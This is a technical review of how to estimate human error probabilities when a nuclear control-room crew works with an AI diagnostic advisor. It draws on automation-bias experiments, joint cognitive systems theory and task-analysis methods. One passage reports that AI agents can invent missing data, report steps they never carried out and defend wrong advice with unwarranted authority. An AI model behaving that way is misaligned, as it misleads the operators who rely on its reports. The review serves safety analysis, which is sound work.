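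The strongest reason to treat a language model as a crew member is that the crew can question it, roughly as a supervisor who doubts a colleague can ask what the colleague saw. A conventional diagnosis program can at most display its evidence and confidence.

Challenging the advisor protects the crew only if its answers differ according to whether its advice is right. Suppose a crew sees a conflicting gauge, puts the chance that the advice is wrong at 20%, and challenges the advisor. If the advisor withdraws right advice 5% of the time and wrong advice 10% of the time, a withdrawal raises the chance that the advice was wrong only to 33%. If it still withdraws right advice 5% of the time but withdraws wrong advice 80% of the time, a withdrawal raises that chance to 80%. Experimenters could measure these rates by challenging the advisor in simulated accidents.

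Bellay and colleagues note that agents built on generative models can invent missing data, report steps they did not carry out, and present uncertain choices with unwarranted authority. A fluent defence of wrong advice could leave the crew worse off than the diagnosis alone would.

A licence shows that an operator has met a known standard, which is part of why a nominal HEP is reasonable. Testing could provide similar evidence for the kind of fixed machine-learning model that Bye thinks engineers can partly validate, but a language model allows too many possible conversations to test them all.

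Azarkhil's list of influences on team performance includes commitment to one's role and concern for safety and quality. An operator who lacks them may notice an error and not report it. No AI advisor carries responsibility in this sense, however fluently it converses, so the analyst has nothing to rate. The supervisor remains answerable for the decision but may scrutinise advice less if they feel some responsibility has passed to the machine.

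The calculation depends most on the premise that an advisor's errors are familiar ones, and this premise fails for both kinds of advisor. Bellay and colleagues match twelve well-known causes of human error with counterparts in AI agents. Fatigue corresponds to having more context than the model can process, and stress to conditions that change faster than the model can respond. The list is useful for thinking of ways an advisor might fail, but SPAR-H's multiplier for a tired operator can't be used to estimate the error rate of an overloaded language model. The paper is a short research proposal and gives no error rates.

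Crew models therefore describe how people miss, misread, dismiss or defer to a message, whoever or whatever sent it, but not how the advisor came to be wrong. An analyst can reasonably use a crew model for the crew's response and treat the advisor's error as a probability estimated from testing, as in the separate-event representation.

### Teammate or tool?

Researchers outside HRA have argued for years about whether to call AI a teammate. The National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming covers what people and AI systems need to work together. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, a prominent critic of teaming language, prefers to think of AI systems as powerful tools under human control, and objects that "teammate" blurs who is responsible. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass made a related case against robot teammates in 2007, arguing that robots lack the mental models and sense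 of self that people rely on in one another.

Calling an AI part of a team does little to settle whether it can be modelled as a crew member, because the term covers quite different arrangements. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) examined 53 papers on experiments with human-AI teams and sorted the teams into five types. One study paired a person with a face-recognition system that controlled access to a building, while another put two people and an AI on a simulated reconnaissance flight. Hughes and Habli conclude that existing definitions don't make clear when an AI stops being a tool, and they doubt that findings transfer safely between types.

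That doubt matters to an analyst because an estimate of h_w from one kind of "human-AI team" may not apply to a control room, even if both papers use the same term. The details that Hughes and Habli use to classify teams, such as who depends on whom and how messages pass between members, are more helpful than the label. If the advisor's diagnosis goes only to the supervisor, the other operators can still form their own view, but they may never see advice they could have corrected. If it appears on a shared screen, everyone can check it, but everyone starts from the same suggestion.

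Whether the advisor counts as a crew member matters when an analyst claims credit for extra people. That credit assumes a fresh view of the accident, which an advisor using the same sensors as the crew doesn't have. Shneiderman's objection to treating computers as teammates is right for this calculation, but crew models can still be used to study how people respond to the advice.

### Simulating the crew with language models

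In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) replace the whole crew with language-model agents, rather than adding one AI system to a human crew, and study how authority and silence spread errors through it. They argue that HRA methods such as SPAR-H treat authority and silence as background conditions and so cannot show how a crew's conversations lead to a mistake.

Each simulated crew has three agents, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2. One has high authority, one relays instructions, and one operates the equipment. Their prompts describe the real people who held these roles at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. In each round, the simulation announces what the plant did at that point in the real accident, and the agents respond in order of rank after reading everything said so far. A further agent then reads the transcript and scores five things:

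- how long the crew took to identify the right diagnosis or recovery action
- the share of procedural decisions that were wrong
- how often the crew suppressed concerns
- whether pressure from the top reached the lowest rank
- how firmly the crew held on to a wrong explanation

Xiao and colleagues simulated the Three Mile Island accident 30 times and the Chernobyl accident 20 times, and discarded eight runs whose scores the software could not read. A run passed if its scores fell within ranges drawn from the historical record. Ten of the 23 valid Three Mile Island runs passed, as did 10 of the 19 valid Chernobyl runs. The passing Three Mile Island crews took 134.8 minutes on average to reach the right diagnosis, compared with 138 minutes in the real accident. The scores showed complete suppression of dissent in every valid run of both accidents.

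These figures are less impressive than they look because another agent, the moderator, was active in every run. After each round, it checked whether the crew's behaviour was consistent with history. If an agent diagnosed the problem too early, or a junior agent challenged a senior one too firmly, the moderator sent it a hidden correction. In both accidents, the most common corrections were meant to stop the agents from reasoning their way to a better answer than the real crew's. In the Three Mile Island runs, these clustered in rounds 9 to 12, shortly before the historical moment of diagnosis. Xiao and colleagues compare the moderator to the unseen social pressures in a real control room, but the moderator, unlike those pressures, acted on information about when the crew was supposed to work out the answer.

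The moderator makes the close match in timing weak evidence. All 23 delays for Three Mile Island fell between 130 and 140 minutes, a span of one ten-minute round. Real crews vary far more in simulators, and a risk model needs that variation to estimate how often a crew runs out of time. The suppression score is also weak evidence, because the moderator corrected agents who spoke up too strongly and the prompts described how far each agent tended to defer.

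All the failed runs missed on the same measure, the share of wrong procedural decisions, which ranged from 0% to 100% in both accidents. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to unstable scoring and regard the pass rates as a lower bound on how faithful the simulation is. However, no valid run failed on any other measure, and the moderator was steering the crew on most of those measures. The simulation has also been tested only on accidents that had shaped its prompts and pass ranges, and it doesn't produce an HEP.

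Parts of the design could still apply to an advisor. An analyst could add a fourth agent that gives a diagnosis at the start of each round, then measure how long the crew takes to challenge the diagnosis when the gauges contradict it. The suppression score could distinguish a crew that ignores a correct advisor from a junior operator who stays quiet because the advisor and the supervisor agree, a difference that an averaged h_w hides. The way authority is scored would need to change, since an advisor can have great influence without any rank.

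The moderator could not carry over, because no historical record exists of a crew misled by an AI advisor in a tube rupture, which leaves nothing to steer the agents towards. In Xiao and colleagues' pilot runs, agents without steering found the right diagnosis much earlier than the real operators had. Such a crew would probably catch wrong advice more often than a human one, making h_w too low. If the advisor and the simulated operators ran on the same language model, the error could go the other way, because the operators might find the advisor's mistakes convincing for the same reason the advisor made them. Only trials with human crews could show which effect is larger.

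## Should operator and advisor be analysed as one system?

Crew models count the advisor's errors and the crew's errors separately, then combine them. One school of human factors research considers this separation a mistake. Its founding paper is Hollnagel and Woods's *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted in 1999), and the pair developed the position in the two-volume *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005, 2006).

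### The pair as the unit of analysis

Hollnagel and Woods define a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. A person fits this definition, and so can a person together with a machine. *Cognitive systems*, Bade's (2008) review of the later volumes, explains that such a system is "joint" when its parts act together as an integrated whole, which the books prefer to call "co-agency" rather than "interaction". In the tube-rupture case, the analyst treats the crew, the advisor and the displays as one unit and asks whether it keeps control of the accident.

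Some failures belong to neither the human nor the machine, which is one reason not to divide performance into human and machine shares. Hollnagel and Woods point out that operators have a mental model of the machine, while the machine's design contains an image of the operator that the designer has to get right. Suppose an advisor's designers assume that crews always read the confidence figure beside a diagnosis, but the crews believe that the advisor displays only confirmed diagnoses. The advisor shows "rupture in generator B, 55%" and the crew isolates B. The advisor worked to specification, and the crew acted sensibly given what it believed. An analyst who has to assign the failure to one of them will choose more or less arbitrarily.

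Hollnagel went further at a 1983 conference on human error. In a passage quoted by Bade, he said that "human error", unlike "decision making", does not refer to anything observable. If he is right, the HEP measures something that analysts have partly constructed.

The other reason is that a new machine changes the human's job. A crew without an advisor looks for an explanation of the falling pressurizer level, while a crew with one judges an explanation already on the screen and must also monitor the advisor. Engineers often divide work by listing what machines do well and what people do well, which overlooks this change. Bade describes a relevant distinction from the 2005 volume between tools that amplify what operators perceive and tools that interpret the process for them, so that they come to know the plant mainly through the tool. A sharper level gauge amplifies, while an advisor that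 names generator B interprets. According to the 2005 volume, more sophisticated computer functions make the interpreting role more likely, and the operator's understanding can then become shallow.

Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, describes an experiment that supports the claim. Three-member teams controlled a simulated remotely piloted aircraft and photographed targets. Sometimes part of a display stopped showing location information, and the two human participants worked around this by sharing what they knew. At other times the third member, a researcher's confederate posing as an AI, failed in scripted ways, such as misunderstanding a request. The only thing that worked was to keep repeating the request, and many teams gave up and went on without the photograph. Some participants blamed themselves, reasoning that the AI should know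 the task better than they did. The "AI" was a person following a script and did part of the work instead of advising, so the result applies only loosely to control rooms, but it does show people changing how they work according to what they think has failed.

### Does the argument rule out separate events?

The position comes down to four steps:

1. What matters to the plant, isolating the right generator in time, is something the crew and the advisor achieve together.
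2. The crew works differently because of the advisor, and the advisor's output is worth only what the crew makes of it.
3. Error rates measured on the crew alone and the advisor alone therefore cannot give the error rate of the pair.
4. Analysts should therefore assess the pair as a whole and not divide its performance between the parts.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. Strigini and colleagues gave up their parallel model of cancer screening for a reason much like the third step. But the fourth does not follow. In the separate-event representation, h_r and h_w already include the advisor's influence on the crew. The model divides accidents by the state of the advice and does not divide credit and blame between human and machine.

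The argument does strengthen a worry that Strigini and colleagues raised, that people may check an improved aid less carefully. Suppose a software update halves w for the advisor in the earlier two-action example (w = 0.01, h_r = 0.001, h_w = 0.3). If the crew behaves as before, the average HEP falls from 0.0040 to 0.0025. But if the crew checks less and h_w doubles to 0.6, the average stays at 0.0040. An analyst who updated only w would then underestimate the HEP as 0.0025.

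The fourth step is strongest for a language-model advisor, because its diagnosis can depend on how the crew describes the event. An analyst can still write down w, but it describes the crew and advisor together, so tests of the software alone will not measure it.

*State of science evolving perspectives on human error* takes a stronger position. It describes a jumbo jet as merely complicated, because engineers can take it apart, analyse the pieces and put it back together. It argues that a system that includes people is complex and therefore indivisible. Taken literally, this would rule out all of HRA, including methods that plants have used for decades. On a weaker and more plausible reading, analysts cannot work out how an operator and advisor behave together by studying each in isolation, but they can still count how often crews with advisors fail in each kind of situation.

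The practical objection to the joint view is that a PRA needs an event with a probability at every branch. An analyst who accepts that view could enter one number, the probability that crew and advisor together fail to isolate the generator in time. That entry is legitimate and requires no theory about whose error it was. But it is hard to measure, since it takes trials of the pair in rare accidents, and like any averaged factor it hides the link between two actions that rely on the same advice. When the supplier updates the software, the analyst also has to measure the joint probability again, whereas a separate w can come from fresh tests, with a smaller check on whether the crew's behaviour has changed.

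Team-level measurements do not solve this by themselves. Cooke suggests predicting the system's response to a failure, and describes a simulated space mission with astronauts, rovers and ground control. Researchers introduced emergencies such as an asteroid strike, recorded who was talking to whom, and looked for significant changes in the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of that pattern as signs that the team was reorganising. The same method could show when a control-room crew notices a problem with its advisor, but it does not produce a probability of failure.

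### A method from autonomous ships

Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA) comes closest to treating human and machine as one system while producing results a PRA can use. Ramos, Thieme and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* for ships that steer themselves while operators in a shore control centre supervise or take over. It analyses ship and operators together and was designed for voyages during which the division of control between them changes.

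The analyst begins with an event sequence diagram, a relative of the event tree, and uses a flowchart of questions about the ship's design to decide which events to include. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, built such a diagram for a small passenger ferry that crosses a canal in Trondheim, Norway. The initiating event is a boat on a collision course. The ferry can avoid one boat by itself, but with two boats the operator has to detect the danger, take control and steer clear. The operator may take control adequately, inadequately or not at all, and the sequence ends in safety, a near miss or a collision.

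Concurrent task analysis then gives the details. Ordinary task analysis breaks a person's goal into smaller and smaller tasks. The concurrent version does this for every agent, human or machine, side by side. As the B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences explains in *Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety*, it describes all of them with the same three phases, information, decision and action, from the model behind the IDAC crew simulation. Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues (2023), in *Safety hazard identification of inspection and maintenance operations for Automated Driving Systems*, distinguish four kinds of task:

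- sequential tasks, which follow one another
- parallel tasks, which go on at the same time, such as monitoring
- trigger tasks, which start other tasks
- interface tasks, which provide input for a different agent

The analyst stops dividing a task once it involves only one of the three phases, or once its dependence on an interface or trigger task is explicit. Without this rule, the breakdown could continue indefinitely.

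*A generic approach to analysing failures in human – System interaction in autonomy* (Ramos et al., 2020) adds fault trees for failures that arise in the exchange between ship and operator, and for failures that start with one and pass to the other. For example, the ship doesn't send an alarm, so the operator doesn't take over. An analyst can reuse the trees' basic events for ships with different designs and levels of autonomy.

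H-SIA keeps one major feature of ordinary risk analysis. Correa-Jullian and colleagues specify that each main event in the diagram should belong to only one agent. The method links the agents through their tasks but still assigns each task to an agent. A strict follower of Hollnagel and Woods might object to this rule, but the events would be much harder to quantify without it.

### The tube rupture as two task lists

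For the ruptured steam generator tube, the shared goal is to isolate the right generator before its relief valve opens. An illustrative concurrent task analysis could look like this:

| Phase | Advisor | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A1. Read the plant's signals (parallel) | C1. Watch the alarms and gauges (parallel) |
| | A2. Detect and discard faulty signals | C2. Read the advisor's diagnosis (depends on A4) |
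| Decision | A3. Rank the possible accidents and name a generator | C3. Compare the diagnosis with the generator levels |
| | | C4. Decide which generator to isolate (triggers C5) |
| Action | A4. Display the diagnosis (interface) | C5. Close that generator's steam and feedwater valves |

Turning the tasks into failures gives three main paths to a generator that nobody isolates in time:

- The advisor displays a wrong diagnosis because A2 or A3 fails, and the crew accepts it at C3.
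- The diagnosis is right, but the crew misreads it, rejects it or closes the wrong valves.
- No diagnosis appears, and the crew doesn't work out the accident from the gauges.

This is the separate-event model again, with an extra state for missing advice. The task lists add detail to it, for instance that C3, the crew's protection against bad advice, may use the same level sensors as A3, so one sensor fault could cause both tasks to fail.

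The lists also do not separate different kinds of failure. *Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis* (Ramos, Thieme and Yang, 2020), which applies the method to underwater inspection vehicles, calls it "success-oriented" because it sets out what each agent must do for the operation to succeed. That makes it a good basis for writing procedures, but an analyst who negates A3 gets "the advisor does not name the right generator", which covers both silence and a confident wrong answer. These need separate HEPs, so the analyst has to split the failure by hand.

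*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) presents a method in which the analyst draws each agent's activity in its own lane and treats every arrow between lanes as an action by one agent that the other must observe. For each arrow, the analyst adapts a general list of failure modes to the application, then traces the causes upstream and the effects downstream. For the arrow from A4 to C2, the list might include a diagnosis that is missing, late, wrong or misunderstood. If the crew can question the advisor, another arrow runs from the crew to the advisor and needs its own failure modes.

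A fuller sketch would have a third column for the people who maintain the advisor. Correa-Jullian and colleagues applied concurrent task analysis to the workshops that service a fleet of driverless taxis, where a mistake may have no effect until the vehicle is back on the road. In a nuclear plant, the equivalent would be a technician installing the wrong version of the advisor's software months before a tube breaks.

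### What changes when the machine only advises

On the ferry, the machine acts first and the operator is the backup, so the operator has nothing to do if the ferry copes with the boat. In the tube rupture, the valves close only if the crew closes them. The crew can therefore fail on every branch, even when the advice is right, so h_r always stays in the calculation.

The evidence from the ferry is also about taking control in a hurry. Cheng and colleagues tested 32 people, half of them licensed navigators and half regular players of video games, on a simulator of the ferry. The operators had 20 or 60 seconds to prevent a collision, and some trials included a warning that the ferry needed help. With 60 seconds, everyone took control in time. With 20 seconds, the results depended on the other conditions:

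| Task | Warning | Share who took control in time |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | Yes | 100% |
| One ferry, light traffic | No | 75% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | Yes | 75% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | No | 0% |

Navigators and gamers did not differ significantly. The sample is small, so a 0% or 100% rate means only that something never or always happened in a few trials. The experiment also left out two of the seven errors in the task analysis, failing to monitor the screens and failing to notice the alarm, because the researchers made sure that neither happened.

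Although the method treats human and machine as one system, these figures are the human's failure rates in a scenario where the machine has already reached its limit. Like h_w, they are conditional on the machine's state. The probability that two boats will appear at once, or that the ferry will fail to detect that it has reached its limits, would have to come from another source.

The values would not transfer to a control room. Crews have 40 minutes or more in the simulated tube ruptures, so seconds matter less and judging the diagnosis matters more. A takeover is also easy to time, because the operator presses a button and the simulator logs it. But a crew may adopt the advisor's diagnosis without saying so, and an experimenter would have to ask them what they believed before and after they read it.

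Warnings may also be harder to provide with an advisor. The ferry can signal for help when it detects a situation beyond its limits. The closest an advisor can come is to report low confidence or no diagnosis, and it does neither when it gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

*Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the case of an AI advisor. It considers remote operators who assist driverless cars, and its system diagram includes a possible advisory tool for the operator. It proposes shaping factors for both the operator and the car. For example, the operator's fatigue and alertness correspond to the car's sensor condition, memory and processing capacity. A new factor, system maturity, covers how much data and testing support the software. The factors could help an analyst decide which conditions to vary in an experiment, but they have no multipliers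 or probabilities yet.

### When crew and advisor disagree

Research on safety in process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, treats disagreement between human and machine as the hazard itself. *A methodology to assess human-automated system conflict from safety perspective* (Wen, Amin and colleagues, 2022) addresses conflict with automated systems. *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems* (Wen and Khan, 2024) addresses conflict with AI, which it locates in observation, interpretation and action.

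In a steam generator tube rupture, the crew and the advisor can conflict over observation, diagnosis or action. The advisor may rely on a level reading that the crew thinks is faulty. Both may accept the reading but explain it differently, one as a rupture and the other as a leak. Or they may agree on a rupture, but the crew starts to isolate steam generator A while the advisor recommends isolating B. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. An independent gauge could settle the first conflict but not necessarily the second.

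The quantity of interest in this work is the risk from conflict, which is not an HEP. The two are related, however. If crew and advisor make the same mistake whenever both are wrong (probability J), the earlier equation for overlapping errors can be rearranged as

HEP = J + (h_0 − J)(1 − r) + (w − J)(1 − q)

The second and third terms cover conflicts in which the crew either was wrong and did not accept the advisor's correction, or was right and gave in. A conflict model could supply both terms. The first term involves no conflict, because the advisor confirms the crew's mistake.

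The earlier example, with h_0 and w both 0.01, q at 0.9 and r at 0.5, shows how much of the HEP can arise without any conflict:

| Errors | Crew and advisor disagree | Both wrong | HEP | Share of HEP without any conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.98% | 0.01% | 0.0060 | 2% |
| Half of the crew's errors shared | 1.00% | 0.50% | 0.0080 | 62% |

More shared errors halve the conflicts between operator and advisor, yet the crew fails more often. A plant that chose the advisor its operators disagreed with least would therefore choose the worse one. Conflict analysis needs a separate estimate of J, for example from simulated accidents with failed sensors. Conflicts may also be useful, because the advisor can correct the crew only when the two disagree.

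### Safety as a problem of control

Engineer Nancy Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats safety as a matter of control and feedback among people, machines and organisations. Its method for analysing hazards in advance, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, has four steps: defining the losses to prevent, drawing the control structure, identifying control actions that could be unsafe, and working out how each could occur.

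Here the advisor clearly contributes to the picture of the plant that the crew acts on, and is not itself a controller in the structure. The crew's control action, closing the valves on a generator, can be unsafe in several ways. The crew may not close them, may close those on the healthy generator, may close them too late, or may reopen them too soon.

Looking for causes can reveal accidents in which nothing breaks. Suppose the advisor revises its diagnosis every few minutes, but the procedure tells the crew to read it only once. The advisor first diagnoses an ordinary leak, then changes this to a rupture in generator A, while the crew is still working from the first answer. In software tests, the advisor would count as eventually right, and the crew followed its procedure. One possible design requirement is that any change of diagnosis must trigger an alert and a fresh check of the generator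 levels. Hollnagel and Woods had this sort of failure in mind. An analyst with only "right" and "wrong" branches could easily miss it, but once it is found, "corrected after the crew read it" can become another state of the advice with its own probability and HEP.

The closest nuclear application concerns maintenance. In *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Joe, Hettinger and colleagues (2023) studied how US plants could use AI and other technology to deliver information to workers. They applied STAMP's accident-analysis tool to an incident in which someone unintentionally started an emergency diesel generator. An important underlying contributor was perceived time pressure, which exposed weak coordination between departments. They then analysed a generic preventive maintenance system and derived six system-level constraints and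 27 design requirements. Inspecting the control structure was enough to reveal missing communication links between parts of the organisation at the same level. These findings are useful to a designer, but they include no probabilities, and the study did not cover crews receiving a diagnosis during an accident.

Analysts can estimate failure rates by combining System-Theoretic Process Analysis with other methods. Bolbot and colleagues (2020), in *A novel method for safety analysis of Cyber Physical Systems*, combined it with event sequences and fault trees for a ship's exhaust scrubber, which removes sulphur oxides. They found significantly lower failure rates for designs that monitored the sulphur sensor continuously or diagnosed scrubber failures. That system is mostly equipment, for which failure data are easier to find than for a crew's judgement.

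*Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles* (Cosmin-Spanoche, 2024) groups concurrent task analysis with System-Theoretic Process Analysis as qualitative methods that can identify hazards for a quantitative risk model. It models how a self-driving truck and its safety driver hand control to each other, but leaves the events without probabilities until real-world or simulator data can supply them. In an event sequence diagram for the tube rupture, the analyst could likewise draw the branch where the crew reads a wrong diagnosis and compares it with the generator levels, but would still need to know how often crews then close the wrong valves.

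## How do people perform when the advice is wrong?

The analyst needs h_w to quantify the branch where the crew reads a wrong diagnosis, and h_r for the branch where the advice is right. Both values come from experiments in which the researchers know whether the advice was right in each case and score people separately on right and wrong advice. Psychologists and doctors have run most of these experiments.

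Automation bias is the habit of letting an automated output replace one's own checking. Researchers who study it use "omission error" for missing something the aid failed to mention and "commission error" for following a wrong instruction from the aid. The NRC uses the same terms for what an operator did wrong, whatever the cause, so "silent aid" and "wrong aid" are safer here.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

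Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for an experiment of this design. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

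The aid gave no advice on 6 of the 100 events and wrong advice on another 6. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never failed.

| State of the aid | Events | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88 | 18% | 6% |
| Silent | 6 | 3% | 41% |
| Wrong | 6 | Not possible | 65% |

With the aid, each student gained about 11 correct responses and lost about 6, so the aided group did better overall. Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that the students without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true for the events the aid got wrong but not for all 100 events. The 3% and the 18% also aren't comparable, because any button press counted as noticing a silent event, while the other events required a correct response.

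In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether a colleague would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. A second person made no significant difference to either kind of error, although the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to do. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't help either, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the share of wrong instructions they followed from 64% with ordinary training to 43%, but it didn't affect what they missed when the aid was silent.

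These results give analysts reason to be wary of crediting a second operator or an instruction in the procedure to verify. However, the participants were students, not operators who had trained together for years.

### Is it the advice, or is it a hard case?

In a British breast screening trial, 50 trained film readers examined 180 cases with and without the kind of computer aid that Strigini and colleagues modelled. The aid had no significant effect on average. The trial provided little evidence about the effect of wrong advice, because the aid missed only about 16 cancers.

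Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues built a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The set contained 30 cancers, 20 of which the aid had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with the aid's output. They missed so many cancers that Alberdi and colleagues recruited 19 other readers to look at the same films without the aid.

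| Cancers in the set | Number | Missed without the aid | Missed with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid marked the cancer | 10 | 10% | 19% |
| Aid marked only other places | 11 | 34% | 47% |
| Aid marked nothing | 9 | 54% | 79% |

Pooling the last two rows gives an h_w of 0.61, against an h_r of 0.19. Most of this gap of 0.42 comes from the films rather than the wrong advice, because readers without the aid had a gap of 0.33 between the same two groups of films.

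The relevant comparison is between aided and unaided readers on the same films, 0.61 against 0.43. That difference of 0.18 may overstate the effect of the wrong advice, because the aided readers also did 9 points worse on cancers that the aid had marked correctly. The 9-point difference was not statistically significant, but Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers to the groups at random, so the aided group may have been slightly weaker or less inclined to recall patients.

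Alberdi and colleagues also worried that some of the cancers were invisible, so they had six experienced readers look at the films again, knowing where each cancer was. Based on this review, they removed six cancers as probably undetectable. On the remaining cancers that the aid had missed, aided readers failed 53% of the time and unaided readers 38%.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two reasons why a missing mark could do harm, even though the aid's makers intended it only to point things out. The aid marked so many harmless features that a film with no marks was informative, and readers may have searched it less thoroughly. Or readers may have noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because the aid had not marked it. The second possibility matters for a control room because an operator can see the right gauge and still be misled.

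These are the two experiments here with all the quantities for the equation. Since the cases differ, each needs two values of h_0.

| Experiment | h_0, cases with right advice | h_r | h_0, cases with wrong advice | h_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, silent aid | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Alberdi and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

In the cockpit task, almost all of h_w comes from the aid, because students without it rarely missed those events. In the screening task, most of h_w was present even without the aid.

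### Newer aids and trained professionals

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of films correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy dropped from 82% to 46%. There was no unaided group, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from harder films. A wrong rating on this scale is also a much less serious error than a missed cancer.

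*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied how readers responded to real mistakes by a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again with the AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixated slightly less often on those films.

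False alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 healthy cases where the AI had marked something suspicious, readers cleared a median of 21% alone and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of the normal films, which six of the ten readers had flagged unaided. The AI put three marks on it with scores of 10% to 35%, and only two readers flagged it the second time. Perhaps the low scores were reassuring. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since the aided reading always came second, but it can't explain why readers got worse at finding the cancers.

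This suggests that an analysis of a steam generator tube rupture needs separate values of h_w for an advisor that fails to mention a rupture and one that reports a rupture that hasn't happened. A single "wrong advice" branch would average a large harm with one that may be zero.

Making their own assessment first barely protected radiologists from wrong AI advice in a study led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 readings (36%) when they saw it first, and changed to it in 61 of 180 (34%) when they saw it after their own first reading.

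Both rates fell to about 17% when participants saw heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. This is encouraging but may not carry over to real errors. The researchers had changed the rating but presumably not the heatmap, so the two may have visibly disagreed in a way they wouldn't when the AI itself makes a mistake. Participants also saw the heatmaps in the last of three sessions, after plenty of practice. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes another experiment, in which explanations made little difference. Biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them.

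Wrong advice from language models also makes people less accurate. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in this group, compared with 90.5% in the group that had advice without added errors.

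That second figure combines cases with right and wrong advice. If the physicians in this group did as well as the others on their three cases with correct advice, they must have been right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, which gives an h_w of about 0.38. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the error rate among those who read the wrong advice was probably higher. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but its age matters less here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

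Experience usually helps when the advice is wrong, but not reliably. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans on which an AI had sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable 63% of the time alone and 23% with the AI, while very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both conditions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), misleading output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant cases, while the accuracy of advanced residents remained stable. But the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study still got more than half of the films wrong when the advice was wrong.

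| Study and type of wrong advice | Share of wrong advice | h_r | h_w | h_0 on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 12 of 40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | — |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 12 of 40 | 0.18 | 0.55 | — |
| Taib and colleagues, missed cancer | 14 of 40 cancers | — | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Taib and colleagues, false alarm | 14 of 20 healthy cases | — | 0.61 | 0.79 |
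| Pesapane's study, AI first, followed altered rating | 30% | — | 0.36 | — |
| AI-trained physicians, planted errors | 3 of 6 | 0.10 | about 0.38 | — |
| Aneurysm scans, inexperienced, false alarm | — | — | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Aneurysm scans, very experienced, false alarm | — | — | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Nothing in this table comes from a control room. The nearest setting is a simulated formaldehyde plant, where *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compares four kinds of operator support and looks for behaviour that predicts a correct response to an alarm. This comparison gives an average effect for each kind of support. Measuring h_w in the same simulator would require deliberately giving operators wrong advice. Stein, writing about AI in nuclear safety review, also finds direct evidence limited.

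### Why thirty crews can be enough

To show directly, with 95% confidence, that crew and advisor together fail less than once in 1,000 demands, a supplier would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. The upper 95% limit on p after n trials without a failure is therefore about 3/n. The Halden study had fourteen crews, and each would have to handle more than 200 tube ruptures without a failure to reach 3,000 trials.

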